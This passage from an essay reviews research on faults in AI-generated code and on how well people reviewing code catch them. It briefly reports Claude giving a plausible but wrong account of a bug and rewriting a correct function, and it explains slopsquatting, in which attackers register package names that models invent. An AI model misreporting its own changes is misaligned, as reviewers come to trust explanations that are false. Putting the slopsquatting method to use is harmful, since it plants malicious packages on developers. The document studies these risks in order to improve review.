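The essay's other case is more worrying. Trail of Bits, a security firm, makes Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. When the tool crashed for a developer, Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust the memory Python sets aside for such calls, and submitted a long pull request that rewrote the function as a loop. The reviewer, who had written the original function months earlier, found the explanation plausible, and the crash no longer occurred with the new code.

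Claude's change to the function left the output empty and made the unit tests fail. The original function had been fine, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The crash came from two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capital letters, which a Mac treats as the same name by default.

In this case, the person best placed to judge the code by reading it was at first inclined to believe the explanation, but running it for a few minutes exposed the problem. This is only one example, and the tests worked. If the tests had been less thorough, the empty output would have been a clue only to a reviewer who knew the tool should have found something.

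Models sometimes delete code unrelated to their task. In Chong and colleagues' study, each of the three models did this in 5 to 9 of the 212 attempts. When asked to add support for one special character to the parser generator packcc, GPT-4o also removed the handling of three others. The project's tests caught that error. Deleted lines appear in a pull request, so a reviewer can find these faults without running the code if they ask why each deletion was necessary.

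### Intent errors

With an intent error, the code correctly does something that nobody wanted. One task asked Codex for a function that returns the options of a command-line program, separated by spaces. It ended with this line:

```python
return " ".join(sorted(flags))
```

The project needed the options in their original order, but `sorted` puts them in alphabetical order. Tambon and colleagues class this as a step nobody asked for. Someone who reads only the code will find nothing wrong with it and might even prefer alphabetical order. Running it doesn't help much either, because the output looks fine unless the reader knows what order to expect. The list of Nivea products that left out "Nivea Men" was the same kind of error.

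Sometimes the error is in the task description. Another task in the same collection described a function that turns a string into bytes, the form in which computers store text, but the project's real function did the reverse. Many of the generated programs followed the description, so they failed the tests and were catalogued as missing corner cases. A reviewer with the same description would have had good reason to approve them.

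This makes the kinds of fault harder to tell apart. A missing case is an edge case if the reader could have worked it out from the description, and a matter of intent if only the project's owners knew about it. The insurance and aircraft examples in *The Specification as Quality Gate* are matters of intent. To catch those faults, a reviewer would have needed a written rule, an example with a known answer, or a colleague to ask.

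Even the owners' own code may not show what they wanted. Chong and colleagues gave three models a description of a function from jansson, a C library. According to the description, the function counts the elements in an object and returns 0 if its input is not an object. All three models' functions were written to return 0 in that case, but the programmer's version returned −1, which C converts to a very large positive number because the function's result can't be negative. A reviewer would have accepted this part of the generated code when checking it against the description, but objected when checking it against the programmer's version. All three generated functions failed to compile anyway, because they relied on something the library did not contain.

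## Invented and misused library functions

The three attempts at jansson's counting function failed to compile because each used a function or field that doesn't exist. Jansson keeps an object's elements in a hash table (a structure for looking things up by name) and stores their number in a field called `size`. Chong and colleagues show that GPT-4o and Ministral 3 instead called a function named `hashtable_size`, while Qwen3-Coder read a field named `entries`. Researchers call such inventions hallucinated APIs. An API is the set of functions and parameters that a library offers to other programs, but the term here also covers invented packages, the units in which programmers download libraries.

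### Completing a naming convention

`hashtable_size` is a good guess because Jansson has functions called `hashtable_get` and `hashtable_set`, and many C libraries name their size functions this way. A model that picks likely tokens will tend to write the name that fits the convention, which is wrong wherever the library doesn't follow it.

Models also get package names wrong. Many commands come in a package of the same name, but the command `huggingface-cli` comes in `huggingface_hub`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives the example of `@ember/service`, which looks like the name of a JavaScript package but is a module inside the main package of Ember, a web framework. Packages for the language Go often have GitHub addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models used this format, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave did not exist.

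Many of these inventions recur when the same prompt is run again. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not reduce the inventions, so the invented name was often itself the probable choice. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so few were misspellings. About 9% were real JavaScript packages. These results fit the idea that the model is completing a convention, but Spracklen and colleagues treat the cause as an open question.

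A model that has never seen a library has to guess its function names mostly from convention. In a small test on Huawei code, *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) found that four small models invented 13% of calls to public libraries and 85% of calls to the project's own functions. A current coding agent can search the project for the right name, so it should invent far fewer.

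### Four cases

The first case is a package that does not exist. This command, shortened here, appeared in instructions that a language model wrote for coding agents:

```
npx react-codeshift ./src
```

`npx` downloads a JavaScript tool and runs it. `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod` are real tools, and the model seems to have blended their names into an invented one. As long as nobody has published a package under the invented name, the command fails the first time someone runs it. A Python program that imports a missing package also stops, usually in its first few lines.

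The second case is a function or parameter that does not exist in a real library:

```python
CountVectorizer(stop_words="english", punctuation_pattern=r"\W")
```

This example, from Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), passes `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, which counts the words in a set of texts. `CountVectorizer` has parameters called `stop_words` and `token_pattern`, but no `punctuation_pattern`. Python raises an error when it runs the line. A C, Java or Rust compiler would normally reject such a call before the program could run.

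In the third case, the name is real but belongs to another version of the library:

```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

Older releases of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted this parameter and later ones removed it, although Miranda-Pena and colleagues list it as imaginary. The line therefore works with an old release and fails with a new one, so running it exposes the fault only if the developer has the same version as the users.

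Giving the model the current documentation doesn't always prevent version errors. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on functions that had changed. In one group of tasks, 43% of the failures came from calling the right function but ignoring documented changes to its parameters. In tasks where the library had added a function, the model called a function that didn't exist in 63% of the failures.

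The fourth case is a real function that does something other than its name suggests:

```python
def base_name(filename):
    return filename.rstrip(".txt")
```

The Python call `filename.rstrip(".txt")` looks as if it removes the ending `.txt`. But `rstrip` treats its argument as a set of characters, and removes every `.`, `t` and `x` from the end until it reaches a different character. It turns `summary.txt` into `summary`, which is right, and `report.txt` into `repor`. The function that removes an ending is `removesuffix`. A compiler or type checker won't report an error, because `rstrip` exists and the argument has the right type. Running the line reveals the mistake only if the tester happens to choose a name like `report.txt` and looks at the result.

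Since nothing raises an error, this fourth case is the most likely to pass review. To catch it, the reviewer has to know what `rstrip` does or be unsure enough to look it up. *When LLMs Lag Behind* suggests that this kind of misuse is common. When models did adopt the updated function, misusing it caused more than half of the remaining crashes and errors, often because the code relied on behaviour the function doesn't have. The study counted execution failures, so its count would not include a silent error like the one in `base_name`.

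It is hard to learn what a function does by trying it out. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) had models work out what unfamiliar functions did by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Only 0.7% of failures by the three strongest models, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 3 Flash, involved imagining results they had not seen. The hardest part was choosing inputs that would reveal the true behaviour. Someone who checks `base_name` with `summary.txt` has the same problem.

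### Calls that the checks do not reach

Python looks up most names only when it reaches them, so an invented function can sit in a program for years if the line rarely runs:

```python
def read_settings(path, log):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except json.JSONDecodeError:
        log.warn_once("Ignoring damaged settings file")
        return {}
```

Generated code might call `log.warn_once` in an error handler meant to keep the program running when a settings file is damaged. If `log` is an ordinary Python logger, it has a `warning` function but no `warn_once`. Every test with a valid settings file passes because the handler never runs, but the first damaged file makes the program crash there.

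A type checker, which looks for invalid calls without running the program, would flag the call to `warn_once` if the type of `log` were specified. Here the function accepts a value of any type as `log`, so the checker normally doesn't flag the call.

To measure how much of this problem such tools can solve, Miranda-Pena and colleagues had six older models write Python for three sets of library tasks. Between 8% and 40% of the answers contained what they classed as imaginary features. The checking methods flagged 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model and the tasks. The researchers then reviewed 600 cases by hand and judged that even an ideal tool of this kind could catch only 48.5% to 77%.

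The tools also flagged some cases for the wrong reason. In one set of tasks, the two standard checkers flagged 19% of the hand-checked cases but identified the mistake in only 4%. The 8% to 40% range is probably too high as well, because the researchers counted every error of four types, even though they traced over a third of the sampled errors in two of the three sets to unclear task descriptions.

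### How often models invent names

The largest count of errors in generated code is in *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which covers 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for programming-contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini classified the errors, and its labels exactly matched those of human experts in 81% to 91% of a test sample.

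With the ordinary prompt, undeclared functions made up about 6% of the compilation errors and nonexistent fields or methods about 3%. The share for undeclared functions ranged from 1.4% in Rust to 16.8% in C. Some of these may be helper functions that the model called but never wrote, so the share of invented library functions could be lower. Values of the wrong type (33%) and missing imports for real library features (30%) were far more common.

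These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a model makes one. gpt-oss-120b, the newest and largest open model of the seven, made far fewer errors. Its C++ programs had 3 errors from undeclared functions and 8 from nonexistent fields or methods, compared with 199 and 86 for Qwen2.5 14B on the same problems.

Nogueira and colleagues also gave the models the error message and let them try again. In 78% of the cases with an undeclared function, the new program no longer had that error but still failed its tests, and only 8% passed. Many of the failing programs may have failed in some other obvious way, but retrying like this can turn an error that anybody would notice into a subtle one.

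The programming language also affects how visible a fault is. When an integer grows too large for its type, Rust's usual test builds stop the program, while C, C++ and Java typically continue with a wrong value. The study excluded programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so it doesn't show how common the fourth case is.

Spracklen and colleagues made the standard measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models Python and JavaScript prompts, and 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names the models returned did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. They got most of the names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, so the figures describe the models' recommendations more than the code itself.

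Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest. He took names from import lines and install commands, so the comparison with 2024 is rough. Unlike a coding agent, the models couldn't look names up, and all of them have stronger successors.

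Small models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python. Churilov had to make a similar correction because an earlier version of his paper had counted some correct imports as inventions when a package's import name differed from its install name. For example, programmers install `scikit-learn` but import it as `sklearn`.

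The rate also depends on the prompt. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that used things that don't exist. The models complied for 94% of the invented packages for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 63% of those for PyPI, the main Python one. Even the largest models complied for 87% of the npm packages and 50% of the PyPI ones. A developer who misremembers a package name therefore can't count on the model to correct the mistake.

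### When somebody registers the name

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next person or agent to follow a model's suggestion of that name installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If nobody had registered the invented name, the install command would have failed with an error that exposed the mistake, but now it succeeds.

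Two researchers have shown that people or their tools will download such packages. One of them, Bar Lanyado, published a harmless package under the name `huggingface-cli`. The security company Aikido reports that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied its install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

The other case is `react-codeshift`, which Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced to a batch of 47 instruction files for agents, written by a language model and published in October 2025. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name, and he registered it with an empty package. After the first day, when automatic scanners download everything new, the package still had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible,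 though download counts don't identify who is downloading.

Real attacks of this kind look rare so far. Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names about six months after the models produced them. Someone had registered 25, and one of those had carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware. The 104 names that all five models invented would be most useful to an attacker, although the registries block some of them.

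Reviewers should check that a package is the one the code's author meant, as well as that it exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) ran a detector on package names from coding models run locally. The detector raised 179 alarms, some of them repeats for the same name. In about half, the package was missing from PyPI. In the rest, the package existed but had suspicious details. One example was `skimage`, whose name differs from that of the well-known project, `scikit-image`. The detector didn't establish that any of these packages were malicious.

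### Do people notice?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people notice invented functions, though it is often claimed that these functions slip through review because they look plausible. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes only automated detection methods. Spracklen and colleagues used no human subjects and assumed a developer who installs whatever the model recommends. The 237 repositories are weak evidence of careless reading, since most were direct copies of the original project and their owners may never have opened the file.

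According to Gao and colleagues, respondents in the Tambon survey thought most bug patterns were easy to identify, especially in an editor that checks code as they type. But when an editor underlines a nonexistent function, programmers don't have to spot the error themselves.

The claim also conflates whether a reader overlooks the invented name with whether the fault reaches users. A reviewer could easily accept `hashtable_size`, but the fault wouldn't reach users because the program can't compile. Reading the code matters much more for an install command, a line that works only with an old release, or a call like `warn_once` that rarely runs. It may be the only check on a misused real function such as `rstrip`.

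Measuring this would not be difficult. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) inserts a plausible invented parameter or package into real code and asks AI judges whether the code is correct, without warning them about inventions. The same test would work with people if the correct examples included real functions they had never seen, to catch false alarms about unfamiliar names.

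## How well people find errors in human-written code

Readers who miss half the faults in generated code may do no better with human-written code. Researchers were measuring how well people find faults in human-written code decades before language models wrote programs.

### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for faults in small programs, such as a text formatter and a database of references. The four programs contained 34 faults. At least 19 were mistakes that the original programmers had made, and the researchers planted some of the others. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

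- **Code reading:** they worked out what each small piece of the code did, built these up into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. They could not run anything.
- **Functional testing:** they ran the program on ordinary and boundary inputs chosen from the specification.
- **Structural testing:** they wrote tests from the code until every statement had run, and only then saw the specification and checked the outputs against it.

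In Basili and Selby's study, professionals found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults by reading than by testing, and about 1.5 more faults per hour, even though they mostly used functional testing at work. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing but worse with structural testing, while the other group did equally well with all three. The programs had no comments, which Basili and Selby considered the worst case for readers.

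Testers reported only 70% of the faults that showed up in their own output. Someone who runs `page_count` on 30 items still has to notice that 4 is the wrong answer.

The professionals' estimates of the share of faults they had found also correlated strongly with the true share after code reading (0.79), but not at all after functional testing. This may be because code reading made them write down what each piece of code did, which exposes gaps in understanding. Few people review a pull request that thoroughly, so these results probably overstate how well ordinary review works.

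### Ordinary review without a warning

Three experiments led by researchers at the University of Zurich come closer to everyday practice. Volunteers, most of them working developers, reviewed a change to a Java program in a web browser and left comments. The researchers had planted faults in the change and counted a fault as found if a comment described it.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) used code for managing employees' holidays. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) used code that registers people for a website. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used five short files, including one for discounts and one for shipping costs.

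| Planted fault | What reviewers knew | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule leaves out one level of customer | No warning | 52 of 106 (49%) |
| Missing `break` in the shipping costs | No warning | 50 of 106 (47%) |
| Unhandled corner case in the holiday code | No warning | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| SQL injection | No warning | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Unchecked quantity | No warning | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Password written to a log | No warning | 1 of 33 (3%) |
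| Password written to a log | Told to look for security faults | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Obsolete password protection | No warning | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Obsolete password protection | Told to look for security faults | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The first three are ordinary functional bugs, and about half the reviewers found each one. The discount bug is a boundary error much like the one in `page_count`. Under the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code tests for `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 pay full price. In the shipping code, a missing `break` makes the program fall through from the British rate to the default one, which doubles the charge.

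In the experiment with the five files, 26 people found both bugs and 30 found neither, about what we would expect if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. This suggests that the reviewers were not split into a careful half and a careless half. The researchers had also removed people who left no comments and spent under ten minutes on the review, so even reviewers who were paying attention missed about half of these simple bugs.

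SQL injection and the unchecked quantity have the same root cause, which is that the program trusts what a user types. With SQL injection, the code pastes the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker can type a command of their own. Textbooks use it as a standard example, and several reviewers said they recognised it at once. With the quantity, the code accepts a negative number, which works in the user's favour. No textbook pattern gives this away, so the reviewer has to think of trying a negative number, and only about a fifth did. (The text of the paper puts the rate at 18%, but its table gives 14 of 66.)

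The one unprompted reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

### Where the fault is in the change

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether file order matters by swapping the first and last of their five files for half the reviewers. When the discount fault was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The missing `break` showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 52% against 43%, which could easily be chance.

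The paper reports that the odds of finding the discount fault fell by 64%, from 34 people finding it and 22 missing it to 18 finding it and 32 missing it. The detection rate fell by less, about two-fifths, from 61% to 36%. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Almost three-quarters of them thought the position of the discount fault had made no difference to whether they found it.

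The effect of file position looks much weaker on real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) followed the files in 330,343 pull requests to see which ones later needed a bug fix. Of the files in first position, 56.7% did, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. A file can need a fix for reasons unrelated to the change under review, and rates above 50% suggest that many did, so this measure could hide a real effect of position on detection.

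In the same data, each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by 60%. One reason may be that large changes include more routine edits that need no comment. Still, a coding agent that changes many files at once could reduce the attention reviewers give each file, whatever the quality of its code.

### Being told what to look for

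Instructions made the largest difference in these experiments. In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues mentioned their interest in security to some reviewers and defined a software vulnerability for them. The share who noticed the logged password rose from 3% to 46%, and the share who objected to MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that attackers can now break quickly, rose from 21% to 61%.

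The paper says that reviewers with security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure also refers to odds. Across both faults and all the groups with instructions, the detection rate was 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate without instructions.

Two of those groups also had a checklist, which made no significant difference. One checklist had 22 questions. The other had only seven, all relevant to the code, and some of them pointed to the two faults. Even so, 13 of the 41 people who used the shorter checklist missed the MD5 problem. Many of those who missed it after being told to think about security said that they lacked the knowledge or experience, and a checklist question is little help to a reader who can't answer it.

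A warning helped less when it came after the review. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues told the 80 people who had missed the vulnerability that there was one and invited them to look again. Twenty found it: 13 of the 28 whose code contained the SQL injection and 7 of the 52 whose code contained the unchecked quantity. Some of the others had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

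These experiments scored only whether people found the planted faults, so part of the improvement could come from reviewers mentioning doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, because they knew the researchers cared about security. But many unprompted reviewers said they had been thinking about structure and readability, which suggests that the instructions also changed where reviewers looked. Prompted reviewers may have looked less at other things as a result. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who took a second look reported the corner-case bug they had missed the first time.

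The size of this effect makes it risky to compare detection rates across studies. Tang's participants repaired 45% to 58% of the errors in Copilot's code, close to the roughly 50% of functional bugs that the Zurich reviewers found. But Tang's participants knew their task was to find and repair errors, and they could run the code, while the Zurich reviewers had neither advantage.

### Looking at a fault without seeing it

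In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to find out what people look at when they fail to find a bug. Their 21 participants, all but one of them students, searched three open-source programs of 50,000 to 1.4 million lines for real memory bugs, such as failing to release memory the program no longer needs. Participants had a report of each bug's symptoms and up to 30 minutes to find its cause by reading the code.

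Participants gave a fully correct location in about 18% of attempts and a fully correct explanation in about 16%. Counting answers that were close raises the success rate to roughly 38%. Difficulty varied widely between bugs. On a five-point scale for locating the bug, the average score was 4.8 for the easiest and 1.7 for the hardest.

People who failed to find an error had often looked at the faulty line, at least briefly, and moved on. Those who succeeded tended to spend longer on the line or come back to it, and reread more of the code overall. Rereading may not have caused their success, because stronger programmers might simply read this way. Smith and colleagues note that some participants did worse than others throughout.

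Reviewers don't have a bug report, so these figures can't be used as detection rates for code review. They do show that readers can have the faulty line in front of them and still miss the error. A tool that records which files a reviewer has opened would count those files as covered even when the reviewer missed the error.

### Students and correct code

None of these experiments measured how often people object to correct code. *Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) did include correct code. The researchers showed 964 students in a first-year C course three short functions, one of which averaged the negative numbers in a list. Each function came in a correct version and in three versions with one planted error: a wrong operator, a wrong expression or an index outside the list. The students listed any errors they found, knowing that there might be none.

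The students identified 34.5% of the planted errors and gave the right answer for 92.8% of the correct functions. Taken at face value, these are a hit rate of 0.345 and a false-alarm rate of 0.072, which give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.9. The students could therefore tell faulty code from correct code to some extent, but were heavily biased towards judging code correct.

The second figure is hard to interpret because MacNeil and colleagues counted a blank answer as saying the code was correct. Of the 649 right answers about correct code, 483 were blank. Some of those students had presumably checked the function and found nothing, while others may have skipped the question. A student who never wrote anything would score 100% on the correct functions and 0% on the faulty ones. Of the written answers, 76% were right, but this figure is probably too low because people who suspect an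 error are more likely to write something.

The experiment also tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, though those results are now out of date. The students missed too many of the planted errors. GPT-4 identified 99% of them but also objected to most of the correct functions, sometimes because they lacked comments or followed a different naming style.

### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Even if reviewers caught each kind of fault equally often in human-written and generated code, their overall detection rates could still differ, because people and models may make different kinds of mistakes. Improta and colleagues made the largest matched comparison. They checked human-written functions and models' versions of the same functions with static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it.

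In Java, the most common warnings about human code were about tangled branching and inefficient loops. The models' code had more warnings about leftover print statements, unused inputs and values that should have been constants. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer severe memory warnings than the human code.

Part of this contrast may come from comparing finished code with first drafts. The human functions came from real projects, where people had revised them and connected them to other code, while the models wrote theirs from a description and a first line. Most of the models were also older, although code from Claude Opus 4.8 still drew warnings on about two-thirds of 600 tasks that the researchers had selected because they tended to produce warnings.

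Whether human or model code looks worse can depend on how warnings are counted. In Python, the human code had about 1.5 warnings per function, and the models' code averaged about 1.3. But the human functions were roughly twice as long, so the human code had about 12 warnings per 100 lines and the models' code about 19. Almost half of the human warnings came from a single rule against using names that begin with an underscore, which programmers reserve for internal use. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. Without those warnings, the human code has fewer than the models' code by both measures.

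A static analyser can count patterns that are suspicious whatever the program is for, such as a variable used before it has a value. It normally can't detect errors that depend on what the program is meant to do, such as showing an empty fourth page or failing to give level 2 customers a promised discount. These counts are therefore weak evidence about whether people and models differ in the subtle errors they make.

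Comparisons based on real projects have different problems. According to Improta and colleagues, Mao and colleagues had to infer which code in their large study was machine-written, and had no human-written version of the same function to compare it with.

Vendors' figures need even more caution. Knowles (2025), *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*, reports that pull requests written with AI contain about 1.7 times as many issues as those written without it. The figure comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. It compared 320 pull requests labelled AI-coauthored with 150 labelled human-only and sorted the issues into its own categories. The two groups contained different changes made for different purposes, so the ratio may partly reflect the kind of work people give to AI. Some of the human-only changes may also have involved undeclared AI use.

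The ratio also mixes serious faults with trivial ones. According to Knowles, logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group and readability issues more than three times as common. The readability figure is surprising, given that Tang's participants praised Copilot's style, and it might depend on what the company counts as a readability issue.

Even an accurate ratio would describe how many faults reach reviewers, not how many they find. If generated code did have 1.7 times as many faults and reviewers caught the same share, 1.7 times as many would get through, even if reviewers read just as carefully.

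### What a reviewer loses and gains

Someone reviewing a colleague's code can ask why the discount starts above level 2, and the author may realise the mistake while answering. The author also usually knows which part was hard to write, and Fregnan and colleagues suggest that authors use this knowledge to tell reviewers where to start. A coding agent can also answer questions and describe its changes, but its account may be as wrong as the code, as Claude's was in the Vendetect case.

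Reviewers also learn which colleagues make more mistakes and can read their changes more closely. In a hypothetical example, two colleagues each submit 100 changes, and 25 of the first colleague's and 5 of the second's are faulty. A reviewer with time to read only half the changes closely can choose the first colleague's and cover 25 of the 30 faulty ones. If one model had written all 200 changes, again with 30 faulty, and the reviewer couldn't tell which were riskier, reading half would cover about 15. The reviewer could regain some of the advantage by concentrating on difficult tasks, but clumsy style, another traditional warning sign, may no longer help.

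A model also has a track record, which is in one respect more useful than a person's because thousands of teams use the same model and can share what they learn about its tendencies. However, those tendencies may change in the next version.

Third, a reviewer may lose familiarity with the mistakes. Improta and colleagues argue that review habits and tools developed around human code, so they may be suited to the wrong mistakes when a model wrote the code. The Zurich results give this some support, since reviewers did much better with a fault they had met before. The bank employee is the clearest case.

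However, a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the author is likely to overlook them, as one of Tang's participants said of debugging their own code. Some machine errors, such as the lion with feathers, stand out because no colleague would make them.

This advantage probably applies least to subtle errors. Models train on code that people wrote, and many of their mistakes are ones that people also make, such as an off-by-one boundary or a missed case. A reader who would have forgotten to handle IPv6 has no advantage when reviewing generated code that omits it. The errors that look most foreign to a human reader are often easy to catch anyway.

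None of the experiments described here can show how much the lost cues matter, because the Zurich reviewers didn't have them either. They were reading strangers' code and could not question the author or consider the author's record. A detection rate of about half is therefore a baseline for reviewing an unfamiliar change, and people reviewing code by a colleague they know well might do better.

None of these experiments gave people matched human-written and generated code and compared how many faults they found in each. Researchers could make this comparison with the paired functions that Improta and colleagues collected. They would need to pick pairs in which both versions give a wrong result on some input, and show each reader one version without saying whether a person or a model wrote it. They would also have to allow for length, since readers have about twice as much code to search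 per fault in the human-written versions.

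## How reviewers treat code they know to be machine-written

In several experiments, reviewers saw the same code with only the author's name changed. Automation bias would lead them to accept more faulty code when it is attributed to a machine, while distrust would lead them to accept less.

### The same code under different names

Two experiments from 2020 tested how reviewers treat code they believe is machine-written. Both used automated repair tools, which came before code-writing language models and look for an edit that makes a program's failing tests pass. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students six bug fixes for jFreeChart, a Java program for drawing charts. People had written four of the fixes and a repair tool had written two. Regardless of who or what had written them, the researchers attributed three fixes, picked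 at random, to a tool called jGenProg and the other three to an invented programmer. The students had ten minutes to accept or reject each fix.

Reviewers judged 65% of the machine-labelled fixes correctly, compared with 60% of the human-labelled ones. They accepted 60% of the machine-labelled fixes and 52% of the human-labelled ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only about 30 decisions under each label, the experiment could have missed a large effect. The acceptance rates are consistent with a true difference anywhere from 17 points in favour of the human label to 33 points in favour of the machine label.

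The students spent almost the same time on each kind of fix, about 350 seconds, but they looked more at the code when a fix was labeled as written by a person and more at the tests when it was labeled as written by a machine. Bertram and colleagues report this shift as significant. However, their main test result (F = 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, so either the paper has a misprint or the evidence is weaker than they claim.

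Looking at the tests helps if the reviewer checks which cases they cover. None of the tests for `page_count` uses an exact multiple, and this gap hides the fault. A reviewer who only checks that the function has some tests will still miss it.

Although the labels were random, the students rated the fixes labelled as human-written more readable and better in style. But they rated the fixes labelled as machine-written higher for overall quality, and felt more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine.

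Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, labelled code changes as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded reviewers' brain activity and eye movements. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the 37 students who took part accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often. They may have been stricter with these changes without being any better at detecting faults. Opinions about the repair tools of 2020 may also be a poor guide to how people see current models.

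In a much larger and more recent experiment, *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a change and decide whether to accept a proposed revision to it. A revision was replacement code offered in response to a reviewer's comment, which a developer on GitHub can accept with a single click. Some revisions were correct and others were not. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label named a person or an AI.

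Singh and colleagues call accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance (a miss, in signal detection theory) and rejecting a correct one under-compliance (a false alarm). The label had no statistically supported effect on either. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that complex code tires people and leaves them unsure, so they rely on the suggestion they are given. They found no statistically supported evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

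This result makes a large effect of the label unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision, that would be about 96 people under each label. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five or ten points.

The finding about complexity may matter more for generated code than the finding about labels. If AI tools lead developers to submit more complicated changes, reviewers will probably approve more faulty changes, whoever or whatever they think wrote the code.

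### Why telling people helped in one experiment

Tang's 28 participants repaired more errors when they knew Copilot had written the code. This seems to conflict with Singh's result, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

Tang's participants could run and rewrite the code, so if knowing the source made them more careful, they could act on that care. Singh's participants had to accept or reject one revision. Someone might look harder at a revision because of its label, still miss the fault, and accept it.

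The comparison groups also differed. Tang's had no information about the author, whereas everyone in Singh's experiment saw one label or the other. Perhaps any remark about where code came from makes people more attentive, which would produce a difference in Tang's experiment but not in Singh's.

Chance is a simpler explanation, because Tang's result was only just significant, and small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect they find. Singh's experiment is better evidence about whether people approve faulty code, because it was much larger and measured approval directly. Tang's result could still hold for repairs, where people have time to act on their suspicions.

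### Longer looks at labelled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before October 2021. In two of the four files, a highlighted header labelled certain lines as generated by an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same lines without the header.

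People looked at code for longer when it was labelled as machine-written. A six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read took 5 seconds more with the label, and a 25-line passage took 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. The label made almost no difference to very short passages. It also didn't change how far people's eyes jumped between points. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time without reading more thoroughly, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

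The length of eye jumps is a rough measure of thoroughness, because someone who reads a passage twice in the same way spends twice as long on it without making shorter jumps. The extra time could have helped, since people who found bugs in Smith's eye-tracking study tended to reread more. The researchers planted faults in all four files but deliberately did not measure how many people found them.

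The label may also have changed more than participants' beliefs about the author. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. Some of the extra time probably went on comparing the code with the prompt. Making that comparison could be a useful habit, because a reader can't find an intent error without some statement of what the author wanted.

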